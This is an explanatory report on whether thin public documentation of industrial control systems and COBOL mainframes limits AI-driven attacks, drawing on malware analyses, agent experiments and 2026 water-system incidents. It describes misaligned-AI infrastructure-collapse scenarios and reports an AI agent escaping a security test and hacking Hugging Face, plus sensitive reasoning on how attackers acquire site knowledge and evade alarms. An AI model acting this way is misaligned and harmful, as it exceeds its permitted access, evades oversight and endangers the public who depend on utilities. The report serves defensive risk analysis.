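# Does scarce documentation of industrial and legacy systems limit AI attackers?

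## Industrial and legacy systems, and what an attacker must know about them

Fairly little information is publicly available online about the computers that run power grids, waterworks, factories and banks. Some of the equipment is proprietary, and its makers publish only part of how it works. Some is decades old, and much of it is set up in a way unique to its site. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from public text. Specialists disagree about whether this shortage limits how many different systems an AI attacker could disrupt, or whether the attacker could get the missing knowledge another way.

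Much writing about catastrophic AI risk depends on whether scarce documentation limits AI attackers, but doesn't discuss the question. A common scenario involves a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists a cyberattack that cripples humanity's infrastructure among the feared outcomes. To do that, the AI would have to operate, or at least break, many systems that different companies built at different times. The Washington Free Beacon's opinion column *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* gave the traditional reassurance that collapse on that scale required "intricate knowledge of the systems operated by many different companies", which few attackers could acquire.

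GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers attacks in which people misuse AI, rather than ones in which they lose control of it. It estimates that causing $100 billion of damage would take a blackout of around 100 million people for roughly a week, about ten thousand times the disruption of any grid cyberattack on record. The attackers would have to hit dozens to hundreds of targets, so it is more important to watch how many different systems and sites they can affect than how deeply they can control any one of them.

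Whether scarce documentation limits AI attackers is mainly a question about an AI that attacks from outside. Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control* describes a different scenario, from a paper for the UK's AI safety summit, in which people have already given critical roles to a misaligned model, which then proves too difficult to stop. Scarce documentation would be little protection there, since the operators would presumably have supplied the manuals themselves. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accordingly look at where people deploy an AI system and what they permit it to do.

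### Controllers, control rooms and mainframes

Operational technology (OT) means computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes the control loop as the basic unit. A sensor measures something, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a target and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor. The loop repeats within milliseconds in some processes and after minutes in others.

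The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and switches machinery according to a program an engineer writes for that installation. The program runs on top of the firmware, the manufacturer's built-in software. When equipment is spread across many sites, such as pumping stations and substations, operators monitor and control it through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software. A SCADA control room has operator screens and usually a historian, a database of past readings.

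All these devices exchange messages according to protocols, the rules for what each part of a message means. Some protocols are open standards, such as Modbus, a common industrial protocol whose specification anyone can read. Others are proprietary, created by a vendor with no published specification. SCADA networks use both. Hazardous processes may also have a safety system, with its own sensors and logic, designed to bring the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. Engineers traditionally kept this system physically separate from the ordinary controls, though some newer designs connect the two.

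Banks and government offices use mainframes, which are large central computers that process huge numbers of transactions with very little downtime. Mainframes are the best-known legacy systems, meaning old systems still in use. Many still run programs in COBOL, a language from 1959. They handle money and records rather than physical processes such as water supply, so they are not OT. But they are similarly hard for an outsider to understand, because the business rules are in private code that has grown over decades, and many of the people who wrote it have retired.

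Stouffer and colleagues estimate that industrial equipment stays in service for 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, compared with three to five for ordinary IT. One reason is that owners cannot stop a continuous process whenever they want to install an update. They plan outages days or weeks ahead, and both the vendor and the customer have to test the change first. Another is that sometimes only one vendor can service the equipment. Owners also extend existing systems far more often than they design new ones, and after twenty years of extensions no two plants look alike. As an extreme case, Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint told Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, that there could be "just 12 of any given system in the world" and that one town might depend on them.

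However, OT increasingly uses standard computers, operating systems and network equipment, which makes it resemble office IT and connects it to the outside world. An intruder who knows ordinary IT may therefore recognise nearly everything in the control room, but still very little of the equipment controlled from it.

### Four kinds of information

"Documentation" covers four kinds of knowledge, which different people hold. Open standards and general engineering are known across the field. Product knowledge is how a make and model of equipment works, and it applies wherever that model is used. Site knowledge is how one installation is wired and configured, and how its parts are named. Process knowledge is how the physical process behaves and what would disturb or damage it.

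Take an invented utility, Alder Valley Water, which treats river water and pumps it to a tank on a hill above the town.

| Fact about Alder Valley | Kind of information | Who holds it | Where there is a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layout of a Modbus message | Open standards and general engineering | Anyone | The published specification |
| How long chlorine needs to disinfect water | Open standards and general engineering | Anyone with training in the field | Textbooks and regulations |
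| What this model of PLC does when it loses contact with the control room | Product | The manufacturer, its dealers and its customers | The manual |
| How the firmware checks a new program before running it | Product | The manufacturer's engineers | Internal design papers, and the firmware itself |
| Memory address 112 holds the level of the hill tank | Site | The utility and the contractor who set the system up | The contractor's list of addresses, and the PLC's program |
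| "Pump 3" on the drawings is now a pump of another make | Site | The maintenance crew | A work order from 2014; nobody corrected the drawings |
| The hill tank empties in nine hours on a hot August day | Process | The operators | No document, though the historian's readings would show it |
| The old main under Mill Street cracks when the pressure changes quickly | Process | Two senior operators | Nowhere |

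The Modbus specification applies equally in Lisbon and Alder Valley. The facts about the PLC apply at every site that uses that model, which could be ten thousand sites or twelve. Knowing about memory address 112 and the Mill Street main doesn't help an attacker in the next town.

Arguments about scarce documentation often treat these kinds of knowledge as one. If somebody leaked the manufacturer's entire archive, it would not show which address holds the tank level. A thief with the contractor's address list would know which number to change but might not know how the PLC would respond. The kinds overlap in places. The program in Alder Valley's PLC is a site document, but the engineer who wrote it had to decide at what tank level the pumps start, so a careful reader could infer a fair amount about the process from it.

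Researchers tend to see knowledge of the physical process as the hard part of an attack. *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (2022) calls understanding the process the main challenge for an attacker and lists where partial information about it can be found, including the control logic, operators' screens, the historian, network traffic, and the engineering drawings that show how pipes, instruments and controls fit together. *PCaaD* (2021), drawing on earlier work on such attacks, notes that no single source gives an attacker enough. Defenders have the same difficulty, and Stouffer and colleagues note that understanding possible physical effects often requires OT experts to talk with experts in the physical process.

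All of those sources are normally inside the utility. They are not on the internet, so they are not in a model's training data, but an intruder who has reached the right computer can read them.

### Three ways for a model to know something

The first way a model acquires facts is training. Developers run a vast quantity of text through the model and adjust billions of internal numbers until it predicts the text well. If a fact recurs often enough in that text, the model can later state it without being given a document. Models learn general water engineering and the Modbus specification this way, but they can't learn about the Mill Street main, because nobody ever wrote about it.

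A model can also use material supplied in its prompt, without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, an attacker could include the PLC's manual in the prompt and ask a question about it. The model keeps this knowledge only while the material remains in the prompt. The document has to exist and the attacker needs a copy, but it need never have been public.

An attacker can also investigate the system itself. A model set up as an agent, meaning that it runs software tools and acts on the results, can read a device's settings, watch network traffic, or change something and see what happens. Investigation also includes reverse engineering, which means working out how a system functions by examining its software, hardware or traffic, and sending a message that tricks an operator into explaining about Mill Street. Investigation can succeed where no document exists,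 but it requires access to the live system, a similar device or a copy of the firmware, and an experiment on a running plant may well set off an alarm.

People who work in industrial security describe attackers using AI for each of these. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, that attackers might once have had to get hold of the device or study its manuals. Alspach quotes others on AI that examines firmware, gathers documentation and supplies what an attacker would once have learned from an engineer. Most of these people sell protection against such attacks, and they were giving opinions rather than reporting measurements.

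Firmer evidence comes from *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), in which five US government agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) reported that attackers were using AI and public information about this widely used family of PLCs to write attack tools. The agencies also reported that the attackers were reading data from the devices to understand the sites they had targeted.

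For attacks on many targets, the important difference is how the effort grows with the number of targets. A model is trained once, and every copy can use that training against every target. Manuals take effort for each product, and investigation takes effort for each site, except where something learned at one site carries over to another. Wieczorek told Alspach that attacking a one-off system now takes "$3 and three minutes with an LLM" (a large language model). This is an offhand figure from an interview, and he was talking about attack code that works against a single organisation, not about learning how a plant behaves. If the figure were literally true and applied to everything an attacker has to learn, the variety of industrial systems would hardly slow anyone down.

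### Breaking in, causing disruption, choosing an effect

How much an attacker needs to know depends on what the attack is for. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) links the impact of an industrial cyberattack to the attacker's intent, capabilities and familiarity with the automated process. It describes such attacks as campaigns in which the intruder builds up access and information until they have enough to devise an effect.

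Breaking into a network takes the least specialised knowledge, because attackers can often get in through ordinary office computers. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) models an attack on a control centre in stages and assumes that the first one succeeds, since ready-made tools exist for attacking what is effectively a regular Windows machine. Going further takes extensive study of the particular system. AI agents can already break into a network without human direction. The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped a security test and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, an IT target with none of the equipment described above.

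An attacker can cause some disruption with just enough product knowledge to stop a controller or alter a setting, without a clear idea of how the plant will respond. The attacks on American water systems in the summer of 2026 seem to fit this description. ABC News' *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026) counted more than 30 targeted systems in that state alone. Sabin reported a month later that the attackers had affected water pressure in some towns, where officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. A device common across infrastructure played a key part in the attacks, which suggests that an attacker can reach many sites with little extra effort by targeting a product they share.

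In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, raised the possibility that a state already inside another country's food or water systems could accidentally cause an outage if it lost control of an AI agent there.

Causing a specific physical effect requires far more knowledge. An attacker who wanted to break only the Mill Street main would have to know that it is weak, which pump feeds it, how the control system addresses that pump and how the PLC would react. They would also have to account for any protective equipment that might activate first. This takes all four kinds of information, and one item exists only in the memories of two employees. Denaburg, who works on cybersecurity at the American Public Power Association, judged AI-assisted attacks more likely to cause noisy disruption, trigger alarms or fail than to damage the physical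 grid. He added that the risk could rise greatly if malware made for industrial systems spreads.

More knowledge does not always mean more harm, though. Stouffer and colleagues describe how losing one communications network at a power company could take a large generator offline, unbalance the grid and cause a blackout that affects refineries and water treatment. An attacker who understood none of this might cause such a blackout by luck, but could hardly rely on repeating it.

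Catastrophe scenarios also differ in how much an attacker must know. To disable a country's infrastructure, an AI might need only crude disruption at enough sites, repeated faster than crews could make repairs. An AI that seized the infrastructure and meant to keep it running would need most of what the operators know, including what they never wrote down, for as long as it depended on the electricity.

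## Three views of how much scarce documentation matters

Few specialists treat scarce documentation as a separate question. They mention it while discussing a piece of malware, an intrusion or a product, so most have offered a premise or two rather than a whole argument. Their remarks support three positions. The first is that scarcity limits how many different systems an AI can attack. The second is that attackers can remove this limit by finding, stealing or working out whatever the training data lacks. The third is that scarce documentation matters little, either because something else is the hard part of an attack or because a damaging attack requires hardly any knowledge. Staff at the industrial security firm Dragos have made remarks that support each of the three.

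### Scarcity is a real limit

1. AI models are unreliable on subjects that their training text barely covers, and much industrial equipment is such a subject.
2. Industrial systems vary so much that an attacker has to learn each unfamiliar one separately.
3. An attacker who fills the gaps by guessing, or by experimenting on live equipment, makes mistakes that alert the operators.
4. Therefore an AI attacker can disrupt only a few different systems before defenders notice and stop it.

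ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli desalination plants, seems to contain a language model's bad guesses. Jimmy Wylie, a malware analyst at Dragos, reported in the company's *ZionSiphon* that the program looked for particular software and folders to confirm that it was inside a desalination plant, and was meant to change the chlorine level through particular files. The software, folders and files were all fictional, and Wylie thinks a language model probably invented them. He estimated that making the malware work would take "easily months of effort" and probably an intrusion into the victim's network to collect information. Another security firm, Darktrace, had judged the malware more dangerous than Wylie did.

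One would expect made-up folder names from a model that had never read about the inside of such a plant. But Wylie also found errors in the parts that spread and delete the malware. Those parts have nothing to do with water treatment and resemble a lot of public code. A weak model or a careless author would explain both sets of errors.

Wylie has also tried to recreate FrostyGoop, malware that targets Modbus devices, using AI coding assistants including Claude. According to the trade site IIoT World's summary of his conference talk, AI sped up the work, but an attacker would still need engineering knowledge and a testbed, meaning real or simulated equipment to practise on. According to the summary, AI also struggles with "proprietary industrial protocols like DNP3". But DNP3, which many electricity and water utilities use, is a published standard, so if models do struggle with it, secrecy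 isn't the reason. Perhaps people seldom write about it, or the difficulty has little to do with documents.

Cary and Cebul's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (2020), which predates today's models, gives the clearest statement of the premise about variety. It points out that one company can make the same product in two factories with very different control systems, because the floor plans, local regulations and machine makers differ. The paper calls this "a natural barrier to reproducing cyber attacks at multiple sites". Trout Software, a security vendor, applies the same idea to AI in *AI-Powered Attacks on Industrial Networks*. Industrial networks mix vendors, protocols and firmware versions, and Trout considers spreading across that mix without human help "an unsolved problem for AI".

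Later evidence partly contradicts Trout's other claims, that models have no grasp of physical processes and so cannot manipulate one to cause damage. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents access to real PLCs running simulated processes, without telling them the protocol or how the data was laid out. The agents achieved a lasting physical effect in 75 of 240 runs.

Cary and Cebul also gave a reason to doubt the barrier they described. Ten companies held 67 percent of the factory automation market in 2019, so plants that look unique often contain the same products.

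As for mistakes, Cary and Cebul mention malware that defenders reportedly discovered in 2014 because it had accidentally triggered an emergency shutdown. AI does not seem to have eliminated such mistakes. Researchers at the security firm Forescout used AI to adapt an attack from one PLC model to another. The adapted attack worked after a lot of human help and more than $500 in usage fees for the last stage, but the researchers ruined the PLC when they tried to take the attack further. This happened on a workbench, but in a running plant the failure would have led someone to investigate.

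How much scarce documentation limits an AI attacker depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to avoid stopping the plant. One who only wants an outage has less to fear from errors, because an accidental shutdown also achieves that goal. If an AI guesses wrongly at Alder Valley Water and the pumps halt, the town still loses its water supply.

For attacks on many sites, the premise about mistakes is decisive if one alarm protects every site, and nearly irrelevant if an alarm protects only the site where it sounds. Suppose an attacker wants to prepare 200 sites in secret and strike them together, and each preparation has an independent 5% chance of setting off an alarm. If one alarm protects every site, the attacker's chance of finishing undetected is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. With ten sites, it would be about 60%. If each alarm protects only its own site,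 the attacker loses about ten of the 200 sites and goes ahead with the other 190.

Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that public warnings don't reliably lead utilities to secure their equipment. On April 7, the FBI, CISA and five other US government bodies published *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which warned of attacks on internet-connected PLCs. They updated it on July 22. The attack on Minnesota's water systems began on July 26, according to The Record's *CISA warns of spike in attacks on water systems*. Investigators were still trying to establish whether Iran was behind it. Whoever was responsible, utilities had had more than three months' notice that attackers were looking for exposed PLCs, and many PLCs were still exposed.

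A second gap in the argument is that learning each system separately need not be slow. Cary and Cebul report that some past attackers spent as long as seven months inside a target before striking. At that pace, one expert team would need about 117 years to work through 200 plants, whereas 200 copies of a model, each as good as the team, could work in parallel and finish in seven months. Variety among systems therefore limits attackers who are short of experts, but it would limit an AI that can run many copies only if each system also posed some other obstacle, such as heavy computing needs, difficult access or a high risk of discovery.

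Nobody quoted so far defends the whole argument, though Trout comes closest. Cary and Cebul expected machine learning to reduce failed attacks by the most advanced groups and to do little for the rest, but they did not predict that variety would hold AI back in general. They had in mind AI that modelled a plant's sensor readings, not AI that read manuals or wrote code.

### The limit can be removed

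1. Somebody has written down most of what an attacker needs, and the attacker can find it in public, buy it or steal it from the target.
2. Where no document is available, the attacker can study the device or its software.
3. A capable model can learn what it needs from material that was not in its training data.
4. Therefore thin training data costs the attacker some extra work, but does not limit how many different systems it can disrupt.

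Matthew Strahan, a co-founder of the security-testing company Volkis, takes this position more openly than anyone else. In *Your industrial control equipment was too annoying to hack* (2026), he recalls a job five years earlier in which he had to decode the private message format of a hospital application. He would have given up if a client had not been paying him, and he now hands such work to Claude. Strahan thinks obscurity worked very well as protection in practice, contrary to what security courses teach, because attackers dismissed obscure systems as "too hard" and went after something else.

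Strahan says that obscurity has stopped protecting systems. He also expects custom industrial systems to contain more serious flaws than common products do, because few people have examined them. If he is right, rare equipment becomes the better target once AI can decode it, which is the opposite of what the scarcity argument implies.

Strahan's evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion. The recent job he describes involved a mobile app with lightly scrambled code, not an industrial controller. A tester can run a phone app as often as he likes without breaking anything, which isn't true of a PLC in a chemical plant. Strahan warns that a model's error could rewrite a controller's firmware or halt a factory, and he tells clients to let only skilled people direct the models. He is also less certain about criminals' motives than about their abilities. Attacking industrial systems used to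 be too much trouble for the money, but he says only "I'm not so sure" about whether it still is.

Small Wars Journal (2025) gives a similar account of legacy equipment such as lifts, traffic lights and water plants. Owners left known weaknesses in place because an update might stop the equipment from working. They avoided harm partly because an attack took expertise and time.

US agencies have made a narrower claim with better evidence. The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack tools for industrial systems, but they were describing the attacks on Siemens S7 controllers. Siemens has the largest share of the factory automation market, researchers have published the flaws in these controllers, and the attackers could start from free software that already communicates with them. The agencies therefore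 observed AI speeding up work on equipment with plenty of public information. AI might do the same for an obscure controller, but the S7 attacks aren't evidence that it would.

The rest of the argument depends on where the missing information would come from, and some of it is already available in scattered sources. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) describes how a model could combine vendor manuals, job adverts, procurement notices and forum posts into a profile of a plant before any intrusion, possibly a more accurate one than the defenders have. At Alder Valley, a job advert might name the brand of PLC and a tender might give the size of the new pump, but neither would show that memory address 112 holds the tank level. In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, a specialist named Thielemann worries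 that AI can take in technical drawings and process manuals "at will from public sources", so that anyone determined enough could learn how a control loop works.

Attackers can also take a site's documents from the site itself. Dragos chief executive Robert M. Lee said in Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* that intruders are "mapping how control systems work", including where commands come from and where they could cause physical effects. Other intruders have stolen project files, the engineers' own copies of a PLC's program.

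An attacker can learn much more by stealing the project file from an engineer's computer than by reading the program from the PLC. In 2017, Green, Krotofil and Abbasi compared two copies of the control logic from one Siemens PLC in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*. The engineer's copy had titles and comments, one of which identified a memory address as a valve. The copy read from the PLC itself could consist of bare addresses, which they found extremely hard to interpret without other information.

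In 2017 Marina Krotofil, who co-wrote that paper, and her colleagues doubted that an attacker with few resources and only public tools could secretly manipulate a process. According to the summary of her later talk, *SecTor 2025 Tracing Adversary Steps*, there are still "numerous nontrivial hurdles", but AI is expected to automate laborious parts of designing a precise attack and partly replace subject experts.

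Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026), the industrial security team of the Russian firm Kaspersky, expects the shortage to shrink. Industrial companies are giving AI tools more and more of their technical problems, and the team believes the tools are accumulating knowledge "that attackers will certainly exploit one day". "Certainly" is too strong, because AI companies would have to train models on what their industrial customers type in, or somebody would have to steal it, and neither is certain.

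Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. One manual covers every site that uses the product, but an attacker usually has to break into a utility to steal its site documents. Getting documents for two hundred sites would take two hundred successful intrusions, or fewer if the attacker broke into contractors who keep files for many customers. The shortage of training text would no longer limit the attacker, but the number of utilities and contractors they could break into might.

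Some facts also can't be learned from either documents or devices. An attacker could not learn about the weak main under Mill Street from Alder Valley's historian unless a past failure had shown up in the readings. Anyone can buy a popular PLC to study, but one of Wieczorek's twelve-of-a-kind systems may never come up for sale.

### Documentation is the wrong thing to count

Green, Krotofil and Abbasi began their paper by noting that people had described attacks on industrial control systems "as both easy and impossible". They explained that the two descriptions refer to different attacks. Crude disruption can be easy, while secretly manipulating a process is very hard. People who think documentation is the wrong measure tend to have one of these attacks in mind, so some reject it because they think attacks are easy and others because they think attacks are very hard.

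The argument from hard attacks is as follows.

1. Sending a command to an industrial controller takes little special knowledge.
2. Causing serious physical damage takes knowledge of the particular site and its process, and usually a chance to test the attack.
3. Equipment manuals do not contain that knowledge.
4. Therefore the shortage of equipment documentation is not what limits serious attacks.

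Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) states this view most plainly. It describes an intruder who destroyed the compressors at an Israeli food producer by misusing the refrigeration controls, and it calls knowledge of refrigeration engineering "the scarce ingredient". It attributes the whole difference between this attack and the ZionSiphon malware, which achieved nothing, to domain knowledge. That is too strong. By the article's own account, a programming error made ZionSiphon delete itself and its developers had left important functions unfinished, problems that better knowledge of desalination would not have fixed.

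Green and colleagues give a more careful version, in which an attacker needs what they call "process comprehension", an understanding of all the physical parts and computers that keep a service running safely. Finding out which memory address corresponds to which valve, and what that valve does for the process, was among the most time-consuming parts of gaining it. They thought people mostly learned what they needed by working in real plants. The attacker must also understand the control room's screens, because he has to deceive operators who would otherwise notice that something was wrong and intervene.

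*SoK* (2026), a review of research on AI and critical infrastructure, reaches a similar judgement about current models. Some AI-assisted techniques may carry over from office IT to OT, but using them effectively still depends on "site-specific engineering context" and knowledge of the protocols, the process and its safety limits. The results of Zhou and colleagues' experiment are consistent with this. Among runs in which an agent had already changed a value that mattered to the process, 44% achieved the objective when the agent saw little of how the process responded, and 64% when it saw more.

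This argument assumes that documents lack the process knowledge, which is true of a PLC manual but only partly true of site documents. Green and colleagues list the basic design of the process and its built-in safety functions among the things an attacker can learn from a PLC's configuration. An attacker who steals enough of these files acquires much of the process knowledge by reading them. The dispute is therefore partly about which documents count as documentation.

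The training data of language models may also cover the engineering. It is textbook knowledge that liquid refrigerant ruins compressors, and textbooks are the sort of text developers train models on. An attacker without "years in an industry", as Help Net Security puts it, could ask a model, but would still have to find out which valve at this plant leads to which compressor.

Help Net Security suggests that AI has begun to supply the scarce knowledge of industrial systems, and cites an intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude recognised an industrial gateway on the utility's network without any briefing on industrial systems, researched the vendor's documentation and then failed to get in. Recognising the gateway took knowledge of the product, but the attacker never got far enough to need to know what would wreck the pumps behind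 it. Dragos concluded that current models give attackers no new industrial capabilities, but that attackers need less knowledge of OT as the tools improve.

The argument from easy attacks has no use for any of this expertise.

1. Many industrial devices accept commands without checking who sent them, and owners have left some of these devices reachable from the internet.
2. Locking operators out or disconnecting a controller takes almost no understanding of the plant.
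3. An attacker can also stop a plant's work by attacking its office IT.
4. Therefore an AI can disrupt many different sites with hardly any documentation.

The American water attacks of July 2026 are the best evidence for this view. The Record reported that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told utilities the intruders had changed passwords to lock out operators and changed the PLCs' network addresses to disconnect the devices. Some utilities had to run their equipment by hand for a sustained period. The FBI received reports from utilities in at least seven states. CPO Magazine reported that the attacks affected more than 100 water systems and caused flooding at some of them, but no contamination. Nothing in these reports suggests that the attackers knew how a particular town treated its water.

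According to Help Net Security, the intruders in the earlier PLC attacks that US agencies link to Iran used the vendor's own configuration software, which the controllers accepted as legitimate. Using this software gets around missing documentation because the vendor's engineers have already built their product knowledge into it, so the user doesn't need to know how its messages to the controller work.

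Attacks through office computers need even less documentation. Cary and Cebul noted that an attacker may only have to gain access to a network before releasing ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, or a wiper, which destroys software. Lee sees ransomware groups causing outages of several days at industrial companies, many of which underestimate the danger because they think of it as "just IT". Strahan says IT compromises have often caused downtime. He adds that companies can usually restore IT from backups, while an industrial system may need a visit from the vendor's technicians.

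Ralph Langner, a control-system specialist known for his analysis of the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, objects to this way of thinking. He complains that discussions too often focus on attackers who cause downtime by disrupting or freezing process control, as if a plant were just another information system, and ignore what an attacker could do to the physical process. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* also describes skilled attackers, calling the adversaries behind the most consequential activity of 2025 patient and aware of the process.

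Langner is right that a single plant can suffer worse than downtime, but the argument from easy attacks is about how many plants an attacker can reach. A more serious problem for that argument is how long the disruption lasts. After a crude attack, crews can switch to manual operation, reset the controllers and disconnect them from the internet. GovAI's $100 billion scenario requires the power to stay off for about a week. To keep systems down that long, an attacker would have to either keep repeating the attack or damage equipment that is slow to replace, which would require knowledge of the plant that the crude attack didn't need.

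An AI might manage the repeated attacks. *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse*, by the AI safety teaching organisation BlueDot Impact, emphasises that operators already have only minutes to decide and that faster attacks may force them to rely on AI defenders. BlueDot judged, around the release of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, that models could not yet run a whole cyber operation by themselves. That limit came from the models' skill rather than from scarce documentation, and the agent that broke into Hugging Face suggests that it is disappearing, at least for office IT.

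A crude attacker also depends on careless victims. The attacks in July worked where a PLC was reachable from outside, sometimes through a cellular modem that a contractor had installed and nobody had recorded. The number of exposed PLCs limits this kind of attack, however much documentation the attacker reads, and owners can reduce that number by disconnecting the devices.

### Where the views disagree on the facts

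Some of the disagreement disappears once people say which attack they mean. What remains comes down to five factual questions.

1. How much of the information can an attacker get? Thielemann thinks that drawings and manuals are there for the taking. Green and colleagues thought that public sources were little help and that people learned in the plants. Both could be right, if manuals are easy to find and the details of individual sites are not. Scarcity would then protect sites but not products.

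2. Can a model use a manual that it has never seen before about as well as it uses its training? If so, thin training data costs the attacker little more than a search for the right file. ZionSiphon can't settle this. The invented folder names suggest that the author gave the model no plant documents at all, so the malware shows only what a model did from memory.

3. Can a model work out a system for which it has no documents? Strahan's experience with software suggests that it can. Forescout's ruined PLC suggests that hardware is less forgiving. It also matters whether the attacker can practise on a spare device or must experiment on the one that is running the plant.

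4. How much does an attacker need to know in practice? For catastrophe scenarios, the important case is an outage that lasts for days or weeks at many sites. Neither the July attacks nor the sabotage of a single food plant comes close to it.

5. How much of what an attacker learns at one site is useful at the next? Cary and Cebul saw both a barrier in the unique layout of each plant and a way past it in the few companies that supply most of the equipment. If most of the work carries over, an attacker can afford to spend months on the first site. If little does, even a model that learns quickly has to start again at every fence.

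## How much of the information is public, leaked or secret

Industrial documentation can be scarce in three senses. A document may appear rarely or never in a model's training data. It may not turn up in a search of the open web. Or it may be out of reach even for an intruder willing to buy it, steal it or trick someone into handing it over.

A document can be scarce in one sense and not in another. *ICSREF* (2018), a project on reverse engineering PLC programs, collected 471 project files from the code-sharing site GitHub, some of them for the energy sector. Anyone could download these files, but nearly all were in formats that a person can't read as text, so a training set built from text would probably leave them out. Alder Valley Water's address list isn't on the web, but a thief could take it from the contractor's server. The only information a thief couldn't take is what the operators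 never wrote down, such as the weakness of the Mill Street main.

If models can use unfamiliar documents, the number of systems an attacker can disrupt depends more on which documents an intruder can get than on what is in the training data.

### Training data

The leading AI companies don't publish the contents of their training sets, so outsiders can't tell how much industrial text the models learned from. The available measurements come from open collections. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted a large web corpus by topic and format. Industrial topics made up 1.7% of it, and documentation of every kind made up 0.6%.

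These small shares still amount to a lot of text. FineWeb, a public corpus that *ManufactuBERT* (2025) searched for text about manufacturing, has about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). If 1.7% of FineWeb is also industrial, that is about 255 billion tokens, or around two million books. But the category is broad, and much of it may be product pages and trade news.

Developers also filter web text for quality, which can raise or lower the industrial share. In *Organize the Web*, one common filter raised it to 2.4% and another cut it to 0.8%. Two companies that started from the same web pages could therefore end up with industrial shares that differ threefold.

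Developers can also add training text that the open web lacks, such as paywalled standards that they buy. *IndustryLLM* (2026), which describes a model for industrial purchasing, combined about 25 billion tokens of filtered web text with about 5 billion from curated and purchased sources, including technical standards and engineering monographs.

Nobody seems to have counted the PLC manuals, protocol specifications or plant drawings in any large training set. There are better figures for program code, especially COBOL.

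### Mainframes

IBM, which makes most of the world's mainframes, puts its manuals online for free. Their many thousands of pages cover the processor, the operating system, the COBOL compiler and the software that handles transactions. A model or a human attacker can use them to learn how a mainframe works, but not how a particular bank decides which payments to block. Those rules are in the bank's own COBOL code, and very little COBOL code is public.

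*OpenCBS* (2022) quotes an estimate that organisations have over 220 billion lines of COBOL in use. For *COBOL-Coder*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for COBOL to train a model on and had 40,829 files left after removing duplicates and junk. Of these, 31,492 compiled, some only after an AI model had repaired them, and they totalled 38.4 million tokens.

At about ten tokens a line, that is one public line for every 57,000 in use. The calculation is rough, since the 220 billion figure is second-hand and the search won't have found every public program. But even if the estimate of private code were ten times too high, there would be only one public line for every 5,700 in use. The public code is also tiny compared with the trillions of tokens that ordinary code models train on.

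Dau and colleagues made up part of the shortage by having an AI translate Java programs into COBOL, and got 279,536 translations that compiled, before further checks. They also used licensed textbooks and tutorials. A model can learn more COBOL from this material, but nothing about any particular bank. An intruder who wanted to learn a bank's rules would have to copy its programs, which describe the rules more accurately than any manual.

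### Industrial protocols

Anyone can get the specifications for the main open protocols, though some must be bought. Modbus and OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between equipment from different makers, are free to read. The standards bodies sell DNP3 and IEC 61850, a family of standards for electrical substations, and a full set of IEC 61850 costs thousands of dollars. Much of their content is also available in textbooks, tutorials and free software. Dragos (2026) reports that politically motivated hackers already target Modbus and DNP3.

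How obscure a proprietary protocol is depends largely on how many people use it. Free software can already communicate with popular Siemens controllers, but nobody may have been interested enough to decode a protocol used in a dozen plants.

No specification contains knowledge of a particular site, but modernising a plant can make it easier for an outsider to understand, because devices that use newer standards reveal more about the site. IEC 61850 has standard names for common equipment such as circuit breakers, and an OPC UA server can provide a list of named values. An intruder who reaches such a device may therefore learn part of the site's layout from it, depending on how carefully the engineers named things.

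### Programmable logic controllers

The large PLC manufacturers publish user manuals on their websites that cover wiring, settings, instructions and error codes. They don't publish the firmware's source code or their internal design documents.

Models lack some of the information that manufacturers have made public. *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (Kersting and Rummel, 2025) reported that current models could write code in the standard PLC languages without help, but lacked information about particular function blocks (ready-made pieces of program) and the customer's existing code. Manufacturers usually describe their function blocks in manuals, so when a model lacks information about them, the cause is often a gap in its training rather than secrecy. The customer's code, however, is private. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an assistant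 that engineers supply with information about their own plant, because earlier assistants didn't retain any.

Researchers have trouble finding PLC programs. *AutoPLC* (2024) tested its code generator on 718 functions from a community library, 45 tasks from a Siemens competition and 23 from another benchmark. Most of these are general-purpose functions and exercises, very different from the program of a working plant. *LLM4SFC* (2025) reports that examples are especially rare for sequential function charts, a graphical language that sets out the steps of a process, because companies keep most of their charts private. *Bridging the PLC Binary Analysis Gap* (2025) attributes the general shortage to intellectual property, vendors' many incompatible formats and owners' worries about critical infrastructure.

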